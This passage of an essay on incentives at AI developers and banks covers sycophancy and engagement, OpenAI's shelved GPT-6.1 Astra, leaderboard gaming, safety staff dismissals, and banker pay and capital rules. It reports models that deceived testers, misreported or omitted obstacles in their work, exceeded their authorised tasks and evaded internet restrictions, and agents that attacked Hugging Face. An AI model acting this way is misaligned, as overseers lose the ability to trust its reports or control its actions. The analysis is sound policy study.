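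How often users return to a chatbot is a distorted measure of how much good it does. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who had received sycophantic answers were more likely to say they would use the model again, and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Saying they would return is weaker evidence than returning, but it agrees with what OpenAI saw in its A/B tests.

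Heavy use may also be associated with harm. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so this does not show that use caused the harm. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to a product because it is useful. Many surely do, but a count of daily users does not distinguish them from those who return for flattery.

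Advertising would strengthen the incentive. Under a flat subscription, another hour of conversation uses computing power without bringing in extra money, although frequent users may be more likely to renew. Advertisements can earn revenue from that hour. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, argued in a newspaper essay that the company was repeating Facebook's mistake. Scripps News quotes her warning that "the erosion of OpenAI's principles to maximize engagement may already be underway". She feared that the company would use what people confide to ChatGPT to influence them in ways nobody yet understands.

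Hitzig was describing where an incentive leads, so her essay is weak evidence that OpenAI had already reached that point. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that advertisements would not affect answers. But OpenAI could keep a promise about time and still pursue a target like the one in the Code Orange memo, because a user who opens the app for one minute every day counts as a daily user.

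### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI again had a model with mixed results, GPT-6.1 Astra, and this time it cancelled the release, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

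Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another way: it was less prone to "laziness", in which a model puts in less effort when a task gets hard. A model that keeps going completes more work, but it may keep going when it should stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

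OpenAI had better evidence against this launch than it had in 2025, when it had only testers' impressions to weigh against favourable numbers. This time it had test results on the faults themselves. It had also told customers that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the previous model, so releasing a successor that did worse would have reversed an improvement it had advertised.

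Customers' interests also differed between the two cases. People often like flattery, so the users who rated the GPT-4o update didn't warn OpenAI about it. But few businesses want software that acts without permission and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI could expect to lose sales over GPT-6.1's faults.

OpenAI was also under much closer scrutiny. In July 2026, models it was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI began to slow its releases soon afterwards. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had expanded its tests of GPT-6 Astra and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) linked the change in launch strategy to both the attack and the technology's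 growing power.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was days away. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Another OpenAI model had got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, and the company had paused training of its most capable models, so a second visible failure would have been very damaging.

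Competition gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. Anthropic released a new model on the day the cancellation became public, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. OpenAI therefore lost something by waiting, but less than a company with nothing else to sell would have, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

The better tests, the commercial interest and the scrutiny all came at the same time, so the comparison can't show which of them stopped the launch. The release rules of 2025 may also have mattered. A decision to shelve a popular model when there was little scrutiny would be better evidence that the rules work without outside pressure.

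Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had planned an October release, so customers got a new Astra only 17 to 47 days late, depending on the planned date. The company had kept the shelved model as a base for further reinforcement learning, and it had resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

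It is unclear how far OpenAI fixed the faults. The safety document for GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That fault resembles one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged this version of it mild enough to accept, but outsiders can't check that judgement without also knowing how GPT-6.1 scored and what standard OpenAI set for release.

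### Choosing a model by its rank

Developers also compete for places in public rankings, which can bring customers and press coverage on launch day. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, became one of the best known. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model there and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

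Testing many versions raises the best score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model and got scores 17 points apart. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical versions will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that enters only one version gets no such advantage.

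Singh and colleagues also found that developers had unequal access to the site's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 30% between them. Developers can train their models on these conversations to suit the voters' tastes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but the team published its methods.

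The site's operator, LMArena, replied that its policy on private testing had been public for a year and was open to every developer. It said that versions differ in quality, so a developer that picks the highest scorer is partly picking a better model. It also rightly pointed out that new votes after the release correct a score inflated by luck. If a version's score is 20 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 27,000 votes reduce the excess to about 2 points.

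New votes do not correct for a model version that is good mainly at pleasing voters. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised for conversation, and that version ranked second. The version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena added it. The customised version's score probably measured what voters liked accurately, but customers could learn little from it about the model they would get.

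LMArena tightened its rules after the Llama 4 episode but continued to let developers test several versions before release. It also began selling evaluations to developers in 2025, so the companies it ranks can now be its customers. A high ranking still shows that people liked a model's answers, though it is weaker evidence on release day than a few weeks later.

### Computing power and research topics

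A safety researcher who wants to experiment on a large model needs the same chips as the people training the next one. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI published no figures that would settle the dispute.

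The promise could be read in very different ways. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year after that. A fifth of the secured amount, spread evenly over four years, would be 5 units a year, or 5% of the company's computing power in the first year and 0.6% in the fourth. Someone who thought the promise meant a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI used each year would have expected 160 units in the fourth year. Even the smaller amount would have been a large budget for alignment research at the time, but according to *Fortune*, the team did not get that either.

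Published research gives a broader view of which safety work companies support. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also asked whether each topic would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

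| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Learning better from human feedback | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Six other topics with at least one paper, or none | 14% or less |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% |

The largest topic, training on human feedback, fits company incentives very well. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend anyone, so even a company that cares only about sales has reason to pay for it. Interpretability has a less direct commercial use, though laws that require companies to explain automated decisions could create demand for it.

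Delaney and colleagues identified three topics that had few or no papers and that companies were unlikely to gain much more reason to study. The first was building small models that deceive people on purpose, so that researchers can test remedies on them. The second was designing systems to be safe from the start, for example with formal proofs, and the third was preventing harm from interactions between AI systems. Together, these topics accounted for three of the 80 papers.

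There was no paper specifically on the safety of interacting AI systems. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. More papers might not have prevented the attack, but it probably gave companies a reason they lacked in 2024 to study the topic.

A count of papers is a rough guide to effort. It gives a short paper the same weight as a project that cost millions of dollars, and it misses work that companies keep private, sometimes for good reasons such as not helping attackers. Researchers' own interests also influence what they study. The count stops in July 2024, so it doesn't cover what developers have done since.

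### Dismissal and standing

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside organisations that OpenAI allowed to examine its records of the attack.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets. Korbak said he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once had access for her work and could not get the IT department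 to remove it.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It said the three employees had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that the company released, a research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

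Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider tell who is right. A company that gives outsiders access to confidential records needs rules about what staff may pass on, and Wang has confirmed that the email access was real. But if the company gave Korbak no details, his former colleagues cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

Colleagues respond to what they think happened, whatever the true reason. Suppose an employee has $2 million of unvested equity and used to think a frank talk with an outside evaluator carried a 1% chance of dismissal. If the employee now thinks the chance is 5%, the expected cost of that talk has risen from $20,000 to $100,000. The employee may stay quiet, and the evaluator may then miss a fault that would have delayed a release.

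Respect from colleagues can also be a reward for safety work. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a talk inside the company about protecting vulnerable users of ChatGPT. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people came up to him afterwards to say how much the work mattered, and that some offered to help. Such approval requires no company spending and doesn't depend on a launch. Even so, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Scripps News reports that his letter described how hard it is to make sure an organisation's principles guide what it does.

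### Which decisions become public

The public hears about a small and unusual sample of decisions. A bad launch leads to complaints, lawsuits and interviews with former staff, but a team that quietly spends two more weeks on tests gives reporters nothing to cover. Suppose testers object to 100 releases, and the company delays 70 of them and goes ahead with 30. If outsiders learn about 20 of the launches and 7 of the delays, the company will appear to overrule its testers 74% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

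Public cases can also make developers look more careful than they are. A company has good reason to publicise its restraint, and OpenAI's head of safety systems discussed the GPT-6.1 decision with journalists on the record. Careless launches that cause no visible harm stay as private as careful delays. OpenAI may appear so often in these cases because it has a very large consumer product and many former employees, and its rivals may have made similar choices with fewer witnesses.

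The GPT-4o case is still good evidence that favourable usage figures can outweigh experts' unease about a release, because OpenAI itself describes the decision that way. One case can't show how often this happens. To find out, outsiders would need a list of every release that testers objected to and what the company did next, and no AI developer is known to publish one.

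## Bonuses, deferral and clawback in banks

Banks record each loan application, who approved it, and whether the borrower later repaid. Nobody has published comparable records for AI releases. Economists have used the bank records to measure what happens when a bank changes how it pays its staff. The strongest evidence concerns loan officers, who judge whether an applicant is likely to repay. Their work resembles that of a risk evaluator at an AI developer, although bad loans are far more common than AI disasters.

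### An experiment with Indian loan officers

For *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) recruited 206 loan officers from Indian commercial banks, half of them with ten or more years' experience. The officers judged real applications for small-business loans of $3,000 to $10,000 that a lender had already processed. The researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted, but the officers did not. Each session contained six files: four loans repaid on schedule, one loan that had gone bad, and one application the lender had rejected.

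The researchers assigned pay schemes at random. The table shows the payment in rupees for each decision, and what an officer would earn in a session by approving every file or by judging every file correctly. It counts the rejected application as a bad loan.

| Scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Decline | Approve all six | Judge all six correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
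| Strong incentive | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Pay for volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |

Perfect judgement earned an officer an extra 20 rupees under the weak scheme and 200 under the strong one, but cost the officer 40 rupees under pay for volume.

Officers approved 71% of applications under the weak scheme. Pay for volume raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points and lowered the profit on each approved loan by up to 5% of the median loan size. The strong scheme reduced the approval rate by less than 4 points, but officers became 11 points less likely to approve a loan that had gone bad. They also read more of each file, and profit per approved loan rose by between $149 and $176.

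The strong incentive worked because the measure included the losses and the officers had only one task. Sales staff found the customers, and the officers approved loans without meeting them. Cole and colleagues chose this type of loan partly to avoid the multitask problem, so their result doesn't show that strong incentives are safe in a job with several parts.

Officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. The ratings had no effect on pay, and the researchers told officers that the staff running the sessions would never review the ratings. Paying officers for loan volume still raised their ratings, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in one estimate and 0.3 in another. Officers may have looked less carefully for warning signs, wanted a record that justified their approvals, or come to believe what suited them. A bank that relied on these ratings could think its loans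 were getting safer when they were getting worse.

Factors other than pay also influenced the officers. Those on volume pay did not approve every loan, although doing so would have earned them the most. Younger officers worked harder than older ones, perhaps because they had longer careers ahead of them. Under the weak scheme, an officer at the 75th percentile of effort read 45% more sections of a file than one at the 25th, while moving from the weak scheme to the strong one raised effort by 23%. Whom a bank hires may therefore matter more than which bonus scheme it uses.

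The main limitation is that no money was lent. A session lasted about an hour, officers typically earned about one and a half times their hourly wage, and nobody could lose their job over a bad decision.

### A US bank that began to pay for volume

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a similar change in real lending. In January 2005, one of the largest American commercial banks cut the salaries of about half its small-business loan officers in New England by 20% and offered them a bonus instead. The bonus score was based 50% on the dollar value of their loans, 25% on the number of loans and 25% on the speed of their decisions. The other officers stayed on fixed salaries.

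The bank wanted officers to find new customers. The number of applications hardly changed, but officers granted 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. They also lent more than the customer had asked for in 17.4% of cases, compared with about 3.5% among officers on salary. Decisions usually took roughly 40 days, and these officers made them about three days faster.

The share of loans that fell at least 90 days behind within a year rose from 4.3% to 5.5%. For every 1,000 loans that salaried officers would have made, with 43 going bad, officers on the bonus would have made 1,310, with about 72 going bad.

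The borrowers' credit scores were as good as before, so they did not predict the defaults. Loan officers also interview applicants and learn things that no score contains, such as whether the business plan makes sense. Agarwal and Ben-David could not observe these impressions, but they infer from the defaults that officers on the bonus ignored bad impressions. A model fitted to the bank's earlier loans also stopped predicting which loans would default, mainly because few of those earlier loans were this large.

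As a safeguard, officers lost their bonus if a later review found unsatisfactory underwriting in more than 5% of their approvals. This didn't prevent the rise in defaults, perhaps because reviewers couldn't hear the interviews and had only the paperwork to check. The bank's risk managers also tracked defaults every month. Early in 2006 they recommended ending the scheme, and the bank returned everyone to a fixed salary.

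The bank picked officers whose personnel records were on one of two computer systems left over from a merger, rather than assigning officers at random. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but it is still good because the two groups had similar applications and made similar loans in 2004. It covers only one division of one bank for one year.

Competition had prompted the change, because other lenders in the area already paid by performance. Heider and Inderst (2012) show how this can happen in a theoretical model. When competition makes finding customers more important, a bank may do best by tying officers' pay strongly to loan volume, ignoring what they learn in interviews and accepting lower lending standards. Lending too much is rational for the bank in this model because it is expensive to reward both sales and careful judgement in the same job.

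### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo rewarded the number of its products that each household held, a measure even further from what its customers wanted. It aimed for eight per household. Managers turned this aim into sales quotas for branch staff, who could lose their jobs as well as their bonuses if they fell short. An April 2017 report by the bank's independent directors found that employees who had broken the rules blamed the pressure to sell more often than the bonus.

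In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal bank regulator and the city of Los Angeles fined Wells Fargo a total of $185 million. The bank's analysis found that staff might have opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards without customers' permission. A wider review in 2017 raised the total to about 3.5 million accounts. These figures are probably too high, because the bank counted accounts with suspicious patterns, such as never being used, and some customers had probably agreed to them.

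The accounts in the first count brought in only about $2.4 million in fees. They were more useful for raising the number of products per household, which Wells Fargo presented to investors as a sign of success. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle investigations by the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The settlement covered a claim that the bank had misled investors about this number.

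Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices, but it kept the sales targets until October 2016, so new employees faced the same quotas as those dismissed.

The $185 million penalty equalled about three days of Wells Fargo's 2015 profit. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve imposed a stronger penalty, barring the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls. Unlike a fine, an asset cap costs a bank more the longer it takes to reform. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, and the bank marked the occasion with an award of $2,000 for each full-time employee.

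The case shows that the threat of dismissal can put strong pressure on staff to meet a target even when the bonus for meeting it is modest. It has no comparison group, so it doesn't establish how much of the misconduct came from quotas and how much from poor supervision.

### Did executives' pay cause the 2008 crisis?

*Deferring Banker Pay* (2013) cites an industry survey in which 98% of respondents thought pay structures had been a factor in the financial crisis of 2008. It is disputed whether the pay of chief executives was among the causes. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) use the term "managerial incentives hypothesis" for the view that pay led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders.

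Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, used data on 95 American banks and other lenders to test whether poor alignment between chief executives and shareholders caused the losses. If it did, banks whose chief executives' wealth depended more on the share price should have done better. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured this dependence as the dollars each chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the share price. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. Larger cash bonuses and options were not associated with worse results.

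The banks' chief executives did not sell off their shares before the crash. They lost an average of $31.5 million on them, although the median loss was about $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the most likely explanation is that the executives took risks they expected to benefit shareholders, and were wrong. The study compares banks that differed in many ways, so it cannot show that large shareholdings caused the banks' losses.

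Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, reply that the losses of 2008 are only part of how executives fared financially. They added up, in 2009 dollars, what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed that year, had taken out since 2000.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
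| Net cash from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |

Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million on paper between the share price's peak and the bankruptcy, but he had already received about $520 million from bonuses and share sales. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses, although the profits they were based on had largely disappeared.

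Fahlenbrach and Stulz show that chief executives did not see the crash coming in 2007. Bebchuk and colleagues agree, but they focus on earlier decisions, such as how far to move into mortgage securities, when an executive could raise that year's bonus by accepting a larger chance of disaster at some unknown date.

But large payouts don't prove that pay caused the risk-taking. Executives at a more cautious bank might also have sold hundreds of millions of dollars of shares, and their remaining shares would have kept their value. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives they studied would have made much more had their banks survived, and claim only that the role of incentives should be taken seriously. Their figures do refute the argument that executives who lost so much in 2008 can't have had bad incentives before.

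Both banks made executives wait five years before selling shares they received as pay. But an executive who receives shares every year can sell one year's award annually once the first five years have passed. Executives at both banks sold shares every year from 2000 to 2007, so they always had some reason to care about the current share price.

### Shareholders do not bear all the losses

Much of this dispute concerns whether executives served their shareholders. Even if they did so perfectly, a problem would remain, because banks fund most of their assets with borrowed money and shareholders can lose no more than they put in. In *How to Pay a Banker* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010), the law professor Lucian Bebchuk asks who long-term results should be good for.

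A bank with $100 of assets might owe $95 to depositors and other lenders, leaving $5 for shareholders. A safe plan turns the assets into $102. A risky plan turns them into $112 or $88 with equal probability, for an average of $100.

| Average outcome | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $7 | $8.50 |
| Depositors, lenders and the government | $95 | $91.50 |
| Total | $102 | $100 |

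If the risky plan fails, shareholders get nothing and others bear the remaining $7 loss. Shareholders therefore prefer the risky plan, although it destroys $2 of value on average. An executive paid in shares prefers it too, even if required to hold the shares until retirement. If the bank had borrowed nothing, shareholders would bear the whole loss and choose the safe plan.

In *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, Bebchuk and Spamann describe pay in bank shares as a bet with borrowed money on the value of the bank's assets. They propose tying pay to the value of everything that funds the bank, including its bonds. An executive paid a fixed fraction of the total in the table would choose the safe plan.

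A study of American banks by Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that banks whose chief executives held more of their wealth in pensions and deferred pay, relative to shares, in 2006 had lower default risk and performed better during the financial crisis. Pensions and deferred pay resemble loans to the bank, because executives may lose them if it fails. But cautious banks may have preferred to pay this way, so the link may not be causal.

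This offers another way to read Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result. Chief executives with large shareholdings may have led their banks into heavier losses partly because their interests closely matched those of shareholders, who had little reason to care about losses beyond their own investment.

### The European bonus cap

From 2014, the European Union limited bonuses for banks' senior staff and other employees who take significant risks. A bonus could not exceed the person's fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders approved.

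In theory, a cap on bonuses makes gambling less attractive. For example, a trader might have a salary of €600,000 and a bonus of 5% of any profit. The trader can choose between a certain profit of €10 million and a gamble with equal chances of a €30 million profit and a €20 million loss. The certain profit earns a bonus of €500,000. The gamble earns €750,000 on average, because the trader doesn't share in the loss. If the bonus cannot exceed the €600,000 salary, the gamble earns only €300,000 on average, so the trader chooses the certain profit.

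However, the cap depends on fixed pay, which the bank sets. If the bank doubles the trader's salary to €1.2 million, the maximum bonus doubles too. The gamble is then worth €600,000 on average, and the trader prefers it again. The bank also owes the trader twice as much in a bad year.

Banks raised fixed pay. Some introduced monthly allowances for particular roles and counted them as fixed pay, until the European Banking Authority objected in 2014 to allowances that the bank could change at will. According to the Authority, the average bonus of European bankers who earned over €1 million fell from 317% of fixed pay in 2013 to 127% in 2014.

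In *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2023), Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner examined executive directors before and after the bonus cap. Banks raised directors' fixed pay to make up for smaller bonuses. More executives left on average, but the increase came from chief executives of poorly performing banks. The researchers found no reduction in the banks' risk-taking, although they call this evidence only suggestive. A bank's overall risk depends on much besides its directors' bonuses, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

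The bonus cap may have weakened incentives for some individuals. But it did not change what banks measured or when they paid, so a trader could still collect a full bonus for profits that later turned into losses.

### Why waiting can help, and why it costs money

Banks use deferral, malus and clawback because bad results can emerge after a bonus is awarded. Under deferral, a bank pays part of a bonus years later. Malus lets it cancel the unpaid part if results turn out badly, and clawback lets it recover money it has already paid. These tools are meant to correct an asymmetry described in a 2011 Cato Institute article, in which executives receive large bonuses in good years but small or no bonuses in bad ones. The article lists proposals to stop executives selling their shares for some years or until they retire.

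In *Only Time Will Tell* (2021), Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp analyse how long an employer should wait before paying an employee. Waiting lets the employer see more consequences of the employee's work, which makes it easier to tell good work from bad. But employees usually value later pay less than immediate pay, so the employer has to promise more.

A simple case shows the trade-off. A banker can save herself $10,000 worth of trouble by being careless. The bank pays her a bonus after a set time, provided that no serious fault has appeared, and each year of waiting reduces the bonus's value to her by 10%. To make care worthwhile, the bonus must satisfy:

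bonus × value of a deferred dollar × difference in the chance of a fault ≥ $10,000

The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Wait | Chance of a fault by then, if careful | If careless | Value now of a deferred dollar | Smallest bonus that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 3% | $0.90 | $556,000 |
| 4 years | 4% | 14% | $0.66 | $152,000 |
| 7 years | 5% | 16% | $0.48 | $190,000 |

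After one year, the bank has learned so little that it has to offer an enormous bonus. Waiting four years is much cheaper. Waiting seven reveals few additional faults, and the bank has to pay the banker more for the longer delay. The best delay depends on how quickly faults appear. In Cole and colleagues' loan files, more than 90% of defaults came within five months, so deferring bonuses for years would add little there. Losses on complex securities may take much longer to appear.

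*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022) examines what happens when a regulator makes a bank defer bonuses for longer than it would choose to. A moderate requirement reliably improves risk management only if the banker has good job offers elsewhere. If she will leave unless her pay is worth at least $500,000 today, the bank must promise her $762,000 after four years, so she has more to lose if a fault appears. If her other offers are poor, the result depends on how information arrives over time. Very strict requirements backfire, because careful management becomes so expensive to reward that the bank settles for less of it.

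### Evidence on deferral, malus and clawback

Cole and colleagues directly tested the effect of delaying payment. In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees for each additional section of a file. With the strong incentive and immediate payment, they bought 1.2 more sections per application than officers on the weak incentive. When the same payment came 90 days later, they bought about 0.5 fewer. When officers were paid for volume, delay seems to have made the loans they approved more profitable, while the number approved stayed about the same.

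The experiment tested deferral without its main benefit, which is that a bank can use the delay to see who repays. The researchers already knew which loans had failed, so the 90 days gave them no new information. The result therefore shows that even a short delay can greatly weaken an incentive, but not that deferral is a bad idea overall.

Cole and colleagues also tried something close to clawback. At the start of a session, they gave officers 200 rupees that the officers could lose by approving bad loans. Officers seemed to read more of each file and lend more cautiously, but the differences were small and could have been due to chance.

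In a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England, Qun Harris, Analise Mercieca, Emma Soane and Misa Tanaka (2018) found that both a bonus cap and malus could reduce risk-taking. The effect weakened when participants had to reach a high target to earn any bonus. Such a target can encourage gambling in the same way as the share-price hurdles in Meta's options.

Field evidence is harder to interpret because banks usually change several things at once. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna (2021) studied the pay rules, including deferral, that Britain introduced after the financial crisis. They reported that British banks then contributed less to the risk of a system-wide failure, but more chief executives left without being forced out. Regulators were also raising capital requirements in those years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the pay rules.

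Outside banking, many American companies adopted clawbacks for bonuses based on accounts that later proved wrong. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) found that managers at these companies then relied less on accounting adjustments to improve reported profits and more on business decisions with the same effect, such as cutting research spending. This is the multitask problem again, since the clawback penalised only one way of improving the figures.

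The choice of trigger also limits which cases a clawback covers. Since late 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover executives' bonuses that were based on misstated financial results, even if the executive was not at fault. Such a rule would probably not have applied to the fake customer accounts at Wells Fargo, because they hardly affected the bank's reported profits and it did not have to correct its financial statements.

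Wells Fargo's board used its own policies to take back about $135 million from two executives. John Stumpf, the chief executive, gave up $41 million in unvested shares, and the bank later clawed back another $28 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, lost $19 million and then $47 million. The board began only in September 2016, after the fines had caused a public scandal, although the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on the sales pressure in 2013. Executives who expect a board to act this late will give little weight to the threat of clawback in their everyday decisions.

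### Britain loosens its rules

Britain kept the European bonus cap when it left the EU, then abolished it on 31 October 2023. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, argued that the cap had pushed up fixed pay, leaving banks with less pay they could cut in a downturn and less bonus to defer or cancel after misconduct. The regulators also thought the cap discouraged skilled staff from moving to Britain, because other financial centres had no cap.

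The evidence on fixed pay supports their first argument. Some banks reversed the earlier shift to fixed pay once they could. Barclays cut its chief executive's fixed pay from about £2.95 million to £1.59 million in 2025 and raised his maximum variable pay. Goldman Sachs allowed bonuses of up to 25 times fixed pay for its senior staff in London. Larger bonuses give a bank much more to withhold when things go wrong, but they also restore the large rewards for successful gambles, which the cap was meant to limit.

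In October 2025 the regulators loosened the rules on deferral too. Some senior bankers had waited up to eight years for the last part of a bonus, but the minimum deferral is now four years. Payments can also begin after one year instead of three. The earlier rules were stricter than those in most other financial centres, and the regulators said the change would make Britain more competitive without bringing back the pay practices that contributed to the 2008 crisis.

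Under Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's theory, the old requirement could have been too long, but whether four years is better depends on how soon bad decisions are discovered. If a bad decision is discovered in the sixth year, a bank that has used the new minimum will have no unpaid bonus to cancel and will have to try to recover money that the banker may already have spent.

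## How banks responded to risk-based capital rules

Rules on bonuses change what a banker gains from a gamble, but not what the bank's shareholders gain. Shareholders also profit from gambles because others bear part of the loss. Capital requirements address this by putting more of the shareholders' own money at stake. A bank's capital is the funding that comes from shareholders, including profits the bank has kept, and losses use it up before they reach anyone else. More capital therefore also lets a bank survive a larger loss.

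The amount a bank needs depends on the risk weight of each asset, which is the fraction of the asset's value that counts in the calculation:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

A €100 million loan portfolio with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 million of risk-weighted assets, so the bank needs €4 million of capital for it. If the bank's own model gives a weight of 40%, the bank needs only €3.2 million, even though the loans are the same. It can pay the other €0.8 million to shareholders or use it to support another €25 million of similar loans. If it pays the money out and the portfolio earns €600,000 a year, the return on capital rises from 15% to nearly 19%. But a loss of €3.5 million, which the bank could have survived before, would make it insolvent.

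A bank that wants a better ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets has several ways to get one.

| Response | What the bank does | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk reduction | Raises money from shareholders, or lends less | Falls, at least at that bank |
| Relabelling | Moves loans into a legal form with a lower weight | Stays |
| Model choice | Produces a lower estimate for the same loans | Stays |
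| Timing | Shrinks for the day on which it reports | Falls for a few days |

Relabelling, model choice and timing are forms of regulatory arbitrage, which means changing the form or reporting of an activity so that a rule constrains it less, without reducing the risk.

### From fixed weights to banks' own models

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed the first international risk weights in 1988. Under this agreement, Basel I, every asset had a weight of 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100%. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, however risky the borrower was. A bank could therefore replace a loan to a safe company at 5% interest with a loan to a risky one at 9% and earn more on the same capital.

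Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, tried to fix this by letting banks use their own models. A bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to pay within the next year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Supporters liked this because banks already gathered the information to run their business. Plosser and Santos (2014) point out in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that this assumes banks will keep producing accurate estimates once a higher estimate costs them money.

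### German banks and their borrowers

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested that assumption with German loan records from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 large ones adopted the model-based approach, while the others kept fixed weights. Supervisors had to approve the models for each type of loan, which took years. In the meantime, a bank's estimates set its capital requirement for some of its loans but not yet for others.

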